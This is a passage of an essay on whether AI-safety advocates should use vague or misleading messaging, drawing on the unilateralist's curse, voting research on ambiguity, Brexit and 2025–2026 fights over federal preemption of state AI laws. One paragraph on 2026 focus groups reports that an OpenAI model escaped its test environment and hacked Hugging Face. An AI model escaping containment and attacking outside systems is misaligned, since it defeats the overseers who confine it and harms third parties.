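Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when several well-meaning people can each act alone in a way that affects everyone, because the person most optimistic about the idea will be the one who acts. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. Thomas Austin, a landowner, did so in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas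 of farmland.

In their model, each of N people estimates the value of an initiative, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If a harmful initiative looks good to any one person with probability p, the chance that somebody undertakes it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the formula used above. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the true value is one standard deviation below zero. Each person then misjudges the initiative about 16% of the time, and with four people the chance that somebody acts is about half.

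They suggest a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. A group could discuss the evidence or take a vote. If its members can't communicate, each can imagine that she is the most enthusiastic, and that all the others have considered the same question and decided against acting. In one version of the model, where initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, two people should each act only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four people the threshold rises to 1. An advocate who is thinking of misleading a committee could likewise ask why the other groups have chosen not to.

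The 65% depends heavily on the groups making errors independently. Campaign groups read many of the same forecasts and talk to one another, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten always reached the same conclusion, the chance that anyone used the harmful message would fall to 10%, but the chance that all ten used it would rise from one in ten billion to 10%. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledge that real people have overlapping information. They also treat a general bias towards optimism as a separate problem, since it can lead even one person astray. If wishful thinking raised each group's error rate to 30%, the chance of at least one mistake among ten independent groups would be 97%.

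The curse can also count against honesty. If nine groups agree to keep quiet about extinction and the tenth tells a reporter what they all believe, the tenth is acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues consider a similar case, Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the documents presumably opposed leaking them, so a vote among those people would have kept the documents secret. But the paper suggests that the vote might include everyone affected, or everyone competent to judge, and that many outsiders might have wanted the leak.

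The people the nine groups are hiding their forecast from would presumably want to hear it too. Once those people have a vote, the curse does count against misleading them, but the argument then relies mostly on something very like Bok's test. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting, as a coalition leader would be doing if they used it to silence a frank ally.

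### Weapons that work for anyone

Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* gives another reason to doubt that misleading people helps in the long run. It calls violence and rhetoric "symmetric weapons" because they work as well for people who are wrong as for people who are right. A health agency can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, but a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man who got cancer from asbestos and was saved by research the company paid for. With only symmetric weapons, Alexander wrote, the best anyone can hope for is "to win by coincidence". Careful debate between people who listen to each other is asymmetric, because whoever is right should be able to find better evidence.

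Misleading vagueness can help either side of a dispute, whether or not that side is right. Ana can use the word "safety" to make a ban sound like testing, and a company, which can probably afford better publicists, can use it to make business as usual sound like caution.

Alexander's argument applies to more than deception, however. Honest emotional appeals are symmetric weapons too, and one of his examples is Martin Luther King. He also thinks people should use symmetric weapons when their opponents do, as long as they don't mistake them for a long-term solution. Someone who expects superintelligence within three years could answer that there is no time for a long-term solution. This is a serious reply, because Alexander concedes that debate changes minds slowly, one person at a time.

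He later had doubts himself, and in another essay, carried by Play Podcasts, he asked whether reason might sometimes favor the wrong side. AI risk could be such a case, because whoever can produce evidence has the advantage in a debate, and the clearest evidence of an unprecedented catastrophe might come only when it was too late. That would give Ana a good reason to use stories and analogies as well as data, but not much reason to mislead, since misleading stories don't help people tell true warnings from false ones any better than honest stories do.

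In November 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, used Alexander's essay against him. Their dispute was about racing to build AI, not about how advocates should word their messages. Alexander had criticized a strategy he called SURA, "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", in which people at AI companies quit and warn the public if they think their work could end the world. He wanted to keep open a "Plan C" in which the more safety-minded companies race ahead of the others, use their lead to make a very powerful AI safe, and release it just before their rivals catch up.

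In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) quoted the passage about symmetric weapons and argued that Plan C was the opposite of what Alexander had once stood for. Anybody can decide that they are the good guys and had better get there first. More generally, he argued that people who are sure they are right may feel entitled to use underhanded tactics, but a world where everyone does so is much worse than one where nobody does.

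Alexander replied that he would prefer a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, a preference Mowshowitz (2026) had already acknowledged in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* while disagreeing with him about SURA. But if bargaining failed, Alexander didn't think the better side should surrender, any more than Ukraine should lay down its arms. Pace (2026) quoted this reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* and offered another comparison, in which drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government and a group of citizens plans to overthrow it first and restore democracy later. A government that had stopped the cartels would have no reason to reward the citizens.

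Buterin's general point applies to an advocate like Ana, who would not want every lobbyist who felt sure of his cause to mislead people. Alexander's reply is harder to apply to her, because she can stop misleading people and still campaign, whereas a company that stops racing may leave AI development to its rivals.

### Consent to drastic measures

Some advocates want policies that would place heavy burdens on people. A worldwide ban on superintelligence might require inspectors in data centers everywhere and might delay new medicines for years. In a democracy, the people who would bear these burdens, or their representatives, are supposed to agree to them. Bok held that deceit robs people of the power to make a knowledgeable choice, according to WWURA's *Lying*, a review of her book. If a legislator votes to limit data centers because an advocate told her it would lower electricity bills,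 she has not agreed to halt AI, even if the limits have that effect.

This objection mainly challenges the premise that only consequences matter, because the advocate would wrong the legislator even if the halt saved her life. In practice, a legislator who doesn't know what the limits are for also can't judge whether they are too burdensome or when to lift them, and she may repeal them as soon as electricity gets cheaper.

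The objection applies when an advocate hides a purpose that she expects would change somebody's vote if they knew about it. The agreements that Sunstein defended don't require this, since allies can have different reasons without hiding them.

The usual reply is that ordinary politics never meets this standard. Few voters read bills, and every law has supporters who keep some of their motives to themselves. Walzer starts from the conventional wisdom that the people who act for us are "necessarily hustlers and liars". The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote that politicians commonly have to make misleading statements and form temporary alliances with distasteful partners. If concealment made a law illegitimate, hardly any law would be legitimate. It would also be strange to hold AI campaigners to a rule that their opponents ignore.

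This is right about perfect disclosure, which nobody could achieve. And some of what Williams lists may not be wrong at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a politician who passes over a trusted colleague to appoint a competent minister from a coalition partner, which is disappointing but hardly immoral. But the fact that politicians often mislead people doesn't show that it's acceptable, just as widespread bribery wouldn't make bribes acceptable. Legislators can reasonably expect an advocate not to hide a purpose that she thinks would change their votes. Someone lobbying for road repairs can usually meet that standard without mentioning his philosophy of government, but Ana doesn't meet it if she lets the committee believe she wants only testing.

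High stakes also strengthen the case for telling people the truth. The worse the danger Ana foresees, the more drastic the policy she will want, and the more she will ask other people to give up. If she only wants companies to report accidents, she can reasonably leave out her forecast, because the reports would be useful whether or not she is right about extinction. But if she wants a worldwide ban, her forecast is the main reason for it, and the people who would have to live under the ban need to hear that reason before they can agree.

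## Does vagueness win support, and does the support last?

When Ana argued for misleading a committee, she assumed that a vaguer message would win more support than an honest one. Political scientists have studied a similar claim about candidates for office since the 1970s, with mixed results. More recently, researchers and pollsters have tested messages about AI. Most of these studies surveyed people only once, so there is much less evidence on whether support lasts than on whether vagueness wins it.

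### A vague promise as a lottery

In *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (1972), the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle treated a vague candidate as a lottery. Voters know what a clear candidate would do, but a vague one might do any of several things, and voters weigh each by how likely they think it is.

Suppose that AI policies run from 0, a complete ban, to 10, no rules at all, and that a voter wants 2. Her loss from any other policy is the square of its distance from 2, so a policy twice as far away is four times as bad. A candidate who promises 5 costs her (5 − 2)² = 9. A second candidate promises only "sensible rules", and she thinks he is equally likely to mean 2 or 8. Her expected loss from him is

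0.5 × (2 − 2)² + 0.5 × (8 − 2)² = 18.

His average position is also 5, but her expected loss from him is twice as large. With squared losses, the expected loss is the squared distance from the voter to the candidate's average position plus the variance of his possible positions, so here it is 9 + 9 = 18. If his average position stays the same, being vaguer can only reduce her support for him.

Shepsle showed that vagueness can help a candidate when voters like risk. Suppose the voter's loss is the square root of the distance instead, so she thinks 5 is nearly as bad as 8. Her loss from the clear candidate is now √3, or about 1.73, and her expected loss from the vague one is half of √6, or about 1.22. Someone who thinks a moderate AI law would be almost useless might knowingly back a vague campaigner for this reason, though she would still prefer a candidate who clearly promised 2.

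The voter with squared losses will also choose the vague candidate if she is confident enough that he agrees with her. If she thinks the probability that he means 2 is q, her expected loss is 36 × (1 − q), which is less than 9 when q is above 75%. A voter who wants 8 will choose him too if she is more than 75% sure that he means 8. He can win both votes this way, but 2 and 8 can't both be more than 75% likely, so at least one of these voters has misjudged him and may withdraw her support when he has to choose a position.

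Page (1976) criticized the theory early on in *The Theory of Political Ambiguity*, objecting that its predictions are weak and that it explains at best only some kinds of vagueness. *Vote choice under certainty, risk, uncertainty* (2025) argues that a party's unclearness differs from a voter's uncertainty, and that treating both as a lottery with known odds is inadequate. A voter may be unsure about a clear party because she wasn't listening, or wrongly feel sure about a vague one.

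### Experiments on vague candidates

*The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (Tomz and Van Houweling, 2009) tested how voters respond to vague candidates, using an August 2007 survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,001 American adults. Respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale, from a large increase in government services to a large decrease, and then chose between candidates presented in pairs. A precise candidate took a single position, such as a medium increase, while a vague one might say that the government should decrease services but not by how much, which covered three of the seven points. Half of the respondents saw candidates labeled with letters, and half saw a Democrat and a Republican. Together they made 2,540 choices between a vague candidate and a precise one.

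In some pairs, the precise candidate and the middle of the vague candidate's range were equally far from the respondent. On average, 48% chose the vague candidate in these pairs without party labels, and 56% did with them. Without labels, only 32% chose the vague candidate when the precise one stood exactly in the middle of the vague one's range, as in the example with 5, but 64% did when the two stood on opposite sides of the respondent. The 32% fits the lottery theory if most people dislike risk, though Tomz and Van Houweling suspect that respondents may have seen a pair differing only in vagueness as a criticism of the vague candidate.

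They also compared each person's choices with the same person's choices when both candidates were precise. A candidate who became vague gained 0.8 percentage points without a party label and 2.1 with one. In close contests the gains were 2.6 and 3.6. All four margins of error include zero, so this is good evidence that moderate vagueness does little harm but weak evidence that it helps.

Party loyalty made the biggest difference. A vague candidate gained 5.3 points among members of his own party, and 10.2 in close contests, without any net loss among members of the other party. People placed a vague candidate from their own party 0.32 steps closer to themselves than the middle of his range, but were roughly neutral in placing other candidates. So people seem to assume that a vague speaker agrees with them only if they already think he is on their side. However, the 5.3-point gain comes from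 only 114 comparisons, in which vagueness attracted seven people and repelled one.

Advocacy groups don't have party labels like the candidates in these experiments, but a legislator who already trusts a group may read its vague statements just as generously, while a suspicious one probably won't. When there were no party labels, people who were extremely sure of their own position were also about nine points less likely to choose the vague candidate, although this estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. A vague AI campaign may therefore do best among people who haven't decided what they want, and it could lose them once they decide.

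The vagueness in the experiments was also limited, since respondents always knew roughly which policies the candidate had in mind. Real candidates seem to behave similarly. Tomz and Van Houweling found that 48% of statements about the level of taxes in the 2007–2008 presidential and vice-presidential debates were precise, and only about 1% left it completely open whether a tax would go up or down. "Companies should face stricter testing" is vague in this limited way, but "AI must be made safe", which Mark Zuckerberg could endorse without supporting any new law, is much vaguer than anything in the experiments.

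### Rivals and broken expectations

Later experiments found that the benefit depends on what rivals offer. In *Varieties of Ambiguity*, Nasr (2023) had roughly 22,000 people in 14 European countries evaluate a precise and an ambiguous party on European integration. Being vague or sending mixed signals worked better than changing position or only attacking opponents. Ambiguity helped when no party offered what the voter wanted, but hurt when a competitor openly agreed with her. *Ambiguous Platforms and Correlated Preferences* (2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which ambiguous platforms won notable support, especially from voters away from the center when one candidate was a known centrist. These results fit the arithmetic above, in which a voter may gamble on a vague candidate to avoid a clear one she dislikes, but has no reason to gamble once someone promises exactly what she wants.

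Simas, in *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, found less encouraging results for a real candidate, Kamala Harris, whose position on health care was unclear before the 2020 election. Ambiguity gave her little or no advantage over two leading rivals for the Democratic nomination, hurt her against Elizabeth Warren among some respondents, and made people view her less favorably relative to Donald Trump.

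An AI coalition faces this sort of competition from its own allies. A vague statement about safety might attract someone who wants a ban if no group is demanding one. Once another group does, she has a clearer alternative. But the coalition is better off than a party, because she can support both groups.

*Promises made, promises kept?* (Schneider and Thomson, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence on what happens when a vague speaker has to choose a side. In the summer of 2024, Schneider and Thomson asked 4,277 American adults about tax breaks for large companies and introduced an imaginary candidate, Gary Clark, from each respondent's preferred party. Some respondents read a clear promise from Clark that matched their own view. Others read that he wanted tax policies that would help the economy grow. After winning his election, Clark voted for or against new tax breaks, and respondents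 rated how much they liked him from 0 to 10.

When Clark voted the way respondents wanted, they rated him about 6.7 whether he had been clear or vague. When he voted the other way, they rated him 4.36 after a clear promise and 4.89 after a vague statement. Vagueness reduced the drop by about half a point, but his rating still fell by nearly two. Respondents also rated him higher on keeping his promises if he had been vague, at 5.03 against 3.98 on average. Contradictory statements were riskier, because people liked Clark less for them even when he voted their way.

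*Do voters prefer clear party positions over ambiguous ones?* (2023) reports a similar pattern from an experiment on nuclear power, social housing and the economy. A precise position helped a party among voters who agreed with it and badly hurt the party among those who didn't. Voters generally thought less of the party once it made a decision in office, and earlier ambiguity reduced this drop only somewhat.

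A coalition that has won an audit law and now asks for a ban is in roughly Clark's position. The experiments suggest that people who disagree with the second demand will still resent it, but a little less if the coalition never promised to stop at audits. But respondents in both studies were judging imaginary politicians within a single survey. A legislator who risked her career by trusting a coalition's promise has much more reason to feel cheated, and she will deal with its lobbyists again.

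### When experts visibly disagree

Advocates might have a better reason to hide their disagreements if seeing experts argue reduces public support for regulation. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) varied how much scientific agreement people read about and found that even modest dissent reduced support for environmental policy.

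Learning that experts agree has a weaker effect on policy views. In an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, a message about the scientific consensus on climate change corrected people's estimates of that consensus by about half a standard deviation. It raised their belief in climate change by at most a tenth of a standard deviation and didn't directly increase their support for public action. Learning of the consensus may also change how credible people find climate scientists, which another experiment examined with 2,545 Americans.

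These findings transfer poorly to AI. Climate campaigners can cite a real consensus that humans are causing global warming, but AI researchers disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe, as the gap between their median and mean estimates suggests. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) compares skepticism about AI safety with the skepticism that delayed climate policy, but also warns that undue alarm could do harm. An AI coalition that presented its experts as unanimous would be claiming an agreement that doesn't exist, and a journalist could expose this by interviewing a few of them.

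The kind of disagreement probably matters too. A dispute over whether pollution is harmful gives people a reason to do nothing, but a dispute over whether the chance of extinction is 5% or 50% may not, since most people would find either number alarming. Experts can also disagree about the number and agree about an audit law, as the two groups of forecasters in Asterisk did. Someone would have to test how that combination affects support before advocates could cite the environmental experiments as a reason to hide the disagreement.

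### What people make of AI warnings

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest recent case for talking about something other than extinction. The study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Jobs scored highest overall, children also scored consistently high, and existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk did better among people aged 18 to 24, but still came fourth.

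Trippenbach and colleagues say this is partly because people are reluctant to think about their own deaths and partly because nothing in their experience resembles an AI takeover. They recommend mobilizing people around jobs and children, which they think will create demand for policies that also reduce the larger risks.

Their method ranks messages against one another, so a message's rank doesn't show whether it persuades people. Two other experiments suggest that this limitation matters. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey in which researchers randomly told some people that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Anil Menon, one of the researchers, concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation were "stubborn". But an experiment with 1,200 Americans found that emotional messages about existential risk from AI increased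 support for regulation compared with a control group. Fearful messages raised people's sense of the danger most, while hopeful ones raised support for regulation most.

The 2025 test also didn't compare a clear message with a vague one. A warning about jobs is definite, and someone who fears unemployment can give it without hiding anything. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't ask whether people mobilized by jobs would later support limits on training powerful models. Their focus groups give some reason for doubt, because participants cared about their jobs but rarely connected them with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

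By the summer of 2026, a real incident had made it easier to talk about AI catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages as they listened. The first script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which worked fairly well with liberals but didn't convince conservatives. The second script instead described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of this and many were horrified. Warnings about future dangers that had seemed like fearmongering now seemed plausible to them.

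The summary gives no sample sizes and mentions no control group, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the incident. But in the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were also more receptive to specific measures, such as reporting incidents and requiring an off switch, than to the vaguer idea of "more regulation".

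Polling also suggests that a campaigner needn't be vague to find a popular demand. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an advocacy group's survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Offered a choice between an outright ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. The 63% doesn't measure support for a ban, because the question offered nothing in between.

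Some audiences will also listen to the most alarming claim in full. The Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* included a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares and a two-sided conversation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event gave a median probability of existential risk from advanced AI of 70% afterwards. They had chosen to attend and were already worried, and nobody tested how long the effect lasted. Legislators with little time to listen may react differently.

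### Whether anyone can steer the Overton window

Advocates who speak mildly often hope that modest claims now will make stronger ones easier to state later. In 2026 the policy researcher David Manheim argued that nobody understands public opinion well enough to carry out such a plan. He accepts that the Overton window exists and moves, but says that to move it on purpose, a speaker would have to predict how her audience will react, how opponents and journalists will respond to that reaction, and how institutions will respond in turn. These groups are also trying to influence one another, and any of them can take over her message.

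Manheim thinks people overrate such plans because they remember the successes. After opinion on gay marriage changed, it was easy to tell a story about which arguments had changed it, but people don't write histories of the slogans that were forgotten. Delay is also easy to excuse, because people can always say that the right time hasn't come.

His AI example is the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. He says many of them feared extinction but spoke of "global catastrophes" to seem respectable, as he did himself. Then the public became intensely interested in AI almost overnight, and prominent outsiders began talking about extinction without any of the preparation that was supposed to be necessary. By his account, the years of caution had moved the movement's public statements away from its members' beliefs without changing which ideas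 were acceptable in public discussion. He concedes that most of the credibility they built seems to have helped, and that his story is the kind of tidy, after-the-fact explanation he distrusts.

Manheim's other main example is "defund the police", a slogan activists adopted in 2020 after the murder of George Floyd. Some hoped that an extreme demand would make moderate reforms look centrist. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez defended the word "defund" by arguing that "refund" and "reallocate" hadn't started a national conversation. But Republicans linked Democrats everywhere to the slogan, and moderate Democrats spent two years distancing themselves from a position most had never held. According to Manheim, the slogan was unpopular even among Black voters who strongly supported the policies behind it.

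"Defund the police" is a good example of a slogan whose supporters lost control of its meaning. Many of them were asking for more than they wanted, whereas Ana is tempted to ask for less. The closer parallel is the slogan's ambiguity, since it could mean abolishing the police or moving some of their budget to social services, and opponents could pick the meaning that suited them. Opponents of an AI coalition could do the same with "safety", which critics on the technology right already treat as a cover for regulatory capture.

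One commenter accepted that some activists were trying to stretch the Overton window, but could imagine others saying they meant "defund" literally, and that asking only for something milder would have misled people about their views. The commenter thought that whether a statement looks strategic depends largely on whether one agrees with it, so arguing about people's strategies tends to replace arguing about the issue. The commenter added that choosing a clear phrase is also a strategy, giving the example that saying companies grow AI systems rather than craft them is as truthful as a technical explanation and much easier to follow. Manheim replied that he was discussing only attempts to influence what will be acceptable to say later, and that he was questioning whether these work rather than accusing anyone of breaking a rule. Another reader observed that people commonly think their own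 side is bad at manipulating opinion and the other side does it all the time.

Manheim also conceded that experts who need policymakers' goodwill should sometimes leave certain things unsaid. When a reader recalled being advised to stay away from an event with British policymakers because his views sounded too crazy, Manheim didn't think the advice was obviously wrong. He said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose alarming article in *Time* drew laughter at a White House briefing, wasn't trying to stay on good terms with officials, but that an analyst at a Washington think tank would have made a mistake by writing it. In his essay, Manheim also allows that planned communication can work when the audience is well defined, the chain of effects is short and the speaker quickly learns whether it is working.

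That leaves a lot of room for lobbying. Ana can predict fairly well that a particular senator will stop listening if she mentions extinction in the first minute, and she will soon find out if she was wrong, but she can't predict whether ten years of talking about accidents will make a ban acceptable. Manheim's argument also can't show that candor wins more support, because the effects of candor are just as hard to predict. But he can say in its favor that people who state their real view hear objections to that view and learn who agrees with them.

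### The campaign to leave the European Union

In the 2016 referendum on Britain's membership of the European Union, the official Leave campaign chose not to commit to a detailed exit plan. Dominic Cummings, who became its campaign director, had given two reasons on his blog a year earlier. Eurosceptics had disagreed for years about basic questions, so it would be almost impossible to write a plan that all of them could support. He also argued that leaving was so complicated that no plan could answer every question, and that a longer plan would contain more mistakes for opponents to attack.

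The campaign was specific about some things. Michael Gove, one of its leaders, said before the vote that Britain should leave the single market, the EU's area of common trading rules. But other Leave supporters wanted to stay in it, at least for a time, as Norway does without being an EU member. The slogan "Take back control" suited both groups, as well as people mainly concerned about immigration and people who wanted freer trade with the rest of the world.

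Leave won by 51.9% to 48.1%, and would have lost if about one in 27 of its voters had switched sides. A plan that put off even a small part of the coalition might therefore have lost Leave the vote. But a clear plan might also have reassured some of the people who voted to remain, so nobody can know whether Leave would have lost.

The winning side soon had to choose a form of Brexit. In July 2018 two leading Leave campaigners, David Davis and Boris Johnson, resigned from the cabinet over Theresa May's proposals for the future relationship with the EU, while Gove stayed. In January 2019 the House of Commons rejected May's withdrawal agreement by 432 votes to 202. Many Conservative Leave supporters voted against it, alongside members who wanted to stop Brexit. Johnson backed the agreement on the third vote in March, but some of his allies refused, and it failed again. Britain left in January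 2020, after Johnson became prime minister, negotiated a different agreement and won an election.

So vagueness may well have helped Leave win, and the coalition's split delayed Brexit without preventing it. But the split did decide which Leave voters got what they wanted, and those who had hoped to stay in the single market helped bring about a much sharper break. In recent years, more Britons have told pollsters that leaving was wrong than that it was right. Disappointment with the form Brexit took may be one reason, and the pandemic and a weak economy may be others.

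AI campaigners can't easily copy this. The referendum offered two options, and the government had promised to carry out the result, so Leave could win first and write the plan afterwards. A legislature normally votes on a written bill, so a coalition will discover its disagreements before it wins anything. The coalition's position is most like Leave's when it only has to stop something, as in the fight over preemption, where a federal law would displace state laws on the same subject. Ana, Ben and Cleo could all vote against preemption without agreeing on what the states should do.

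## What happens when a broad coalition must accept or refuse a deal?

In 2025, American campaigners against federal preemption only had to stop a bill. The next year, two members of Congress offered new safety rules in exchange for overriding some state laws, and the allies had to decide how much they valued those rules.

The wording of the federal law determines how much preemption limits the states. A federal rule can be a floor, which lets states demand more of companies, or a ceiling, which doesn't. Congress can also forbid states to regulate something even if it sets no rule of its own.

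### A moratorium that everyone could oppose

In 2025, House Republicans tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation by putting it in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a huge tax and spending bill. A campaign letter, Action Network's *Urge Your Senators to OPPOSE the Ban on State AI Regulation!*, objected that this would undo protections against data brokers, facial recognition and discrimination by algorithms.

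Other opponents of the moratorium had different reasons. *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce*, an announcement by the children's online safety group Common Sense Media, included statements from two of the group's partners. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies for AI rules, was worried about losing transparency requirements, rules for young people online, and protections for artists. Alison Rice of Accountable Tech called the moratorium a "decade-long vacation from accountability" for AI companies. Seventeen Republican governors objected that it would take away their states' powers.

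Shortly before the vote, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main defender in the Senate. Under the compromise, the moratorium would have lasted five years and exempted some laws protecting children and artists. This could have split the alliance, because it offered something to child-safety groups and musicians but nothing to people worried about catastrophic risks. But critics said the exemptions were too weak, and Blackburn abandoned the deal within days. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Not all 99 agreed with the campaign, since even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost.

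The allies had been open about why they opposed the moratorium, so their agreement was fair even though their reasons differed. They didn't need to discuss which state laws each would give up for a good federal law, because nobody was offering one.

Their opponents tried a second time that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but Republicans later dropped preemption from the annual defense bill. In March 2026 the White House proposed a narrower version. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, states would keep general laws that protect children and prevent fraud, but could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

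### What the Great American AI Act offered

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had called the 2025 moratorium "morally bankrupt". On 4 June 2026, she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Legislators publish discussion drafts for comment before they formally introduce a bill.

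The draft's safety rules applied to companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the main rules. Each company would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, which the draft defined as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or destroying more than $1 billion in property. It would have to report safety incidents within 15 days and imminent dangers within 24 hours. Twice a year, a federally licensed auditor would check whether the company was following the rules and its plan was adequate. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

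Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who works on catastrophic risks from AI, thought the safety groups stood to gain from the draft even though California, New York and Illinois already had similar laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft's safety rules the best federal framework yet proposed. The Illinois law, for instance, requires audits, but the companies choose and pay their auditors, and Bullock expected auditors to compete for customers by causing them as little trouble as possible. Under the draft, a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could license auditors, set minimum standards for their work and write rules on conflicts of interest. The draft would authorize the agency to spend $100 million a year, compared with its current budget of $15 million.

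In return, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's staff gave their interpretation of this in *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). The three state safety laws would become federal standards, which state attorneys general could still enforce. California would lose its law on training data summaries and part of its law on watermarks. States would keep laws on how people use AI once a company has released it, and general laws on civil rights, labor, privacy and child sexual abuse material.

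Bullock thought courts would read the clause much more broadly. He pointed to a case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from mistreated pigs. Federal law stopped states from regulating how slaughterhouses operated, and the ban in effect did that. A court could likewise treat a state chatbot law as a law about development if a company could stop its chatbot from harming children only by retraining the model. Bullock was unsure whether such laws would survive, but he was almost certain that the draft would override Colorado's law on automated decisions and a Texas ban on developing AI systems that impersonate a child while describing sexual conduct.

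### The refusals

*Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. NetChoice, an industry group, supported the effort in general but disliked the "aggressive auditing regime".

Groups that campaign on AI safety also refused the draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but told Roll Call that a national standard should protect "at least as much as it preempts". He said that existing state laws did far more for children and consumers. In MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, ARI's Carson argued that the draft would make federal protections a limit on what states could do rather than a minimum. He said that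 state lawmakers had protected families for two decades while Congress stalled, and called restricting them "a generational mistake". ARI's statement did not mention the audits or the incident reports.

ARI also helped organize a letter in which 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed the preemption clause. *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from the office of State Senator Michael Moore, says a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican led the effort. The legislators objected to overriding state laws before Congress had created comprehensive protections.

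### "Amazing Grace" and "Protect Our Rights"

By then ARI was already running ads in Trahan's district. MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* introduced two, "Amazing Grace" and "Protect Our Rights", and asked voters to call Trahan and sign a petition at NoBigTechImmunity.com. Carson said the campaign was about "mobilizing a broad coalition", and that there were many ways to pass federal safeguards without removing state protections for children, civil rights and privacy.

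In *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle*, the Massachusetts columnist Keller described two ads about Trahan. "Protect Our Rights" opened with footage of 1960s civil rights demonstrations, then claimed that "AI oligarchs" wanted to roll back those rights and that Trahan was taking their side. "Amazing Grace" played the hymn over headlines about a boy's suicide, a chatbot that hinted a child should kill his parents, and another that may have advised a school gunman, and ended by asking viewers to tell Trahan not to block state safeguards. Keller put the cost of the two ads at six figures and called them character assassination.

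The subjects of the ads had some connection to the draft, which, if Bullock is right, would have overridden at least one law about automated decisions, one about child sexual abuse material, and perhaps many about chatbots. But the ads presented a disputed reading of one clause as fact, and viewers would not have guessed that general civil rights laws would survive or that people could still sue a company over a dangerous product. Carson was much more careful in a *Boston Globe* op-ed, where he acknowledged that the draft "does not ban every state AI law", that it preserved many rules about AI after release, and that Trahan was right to want federal standards. A thirty-second ad can't include every qualification, but someone who saw only the ads would have been misled about the bill and probably about Carson's own opinion.

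The ads also left out the draft's safety rules. ARI had a partial excuse, because it launched the campaign on Monday 1 June and the draft became public only on Thursday. But this also means ARI had publicly committed to opposing the deal before the public could see what Trahan had won in exchange.

### Leicht's criticism and the replies

The policy writer Anton Leicht thought this commitment resulted from the 2025 victory. The following month, he argued in *The Flood* that the leading safety groups had made two tactical choices. They had decided that time was on their side, so they should quickly defeat any early deal and wait for a better one. They had also committed to an "almost impossibly broad" alliance, ranging from loyal Democrats to the populist right. That alliance was very good at blocking things, but most of its members, including unions and child-safety groups, would never give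 up state laws in exchange for "narrow AI safety". Leicht warned that safety advocates could end up acting like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat".

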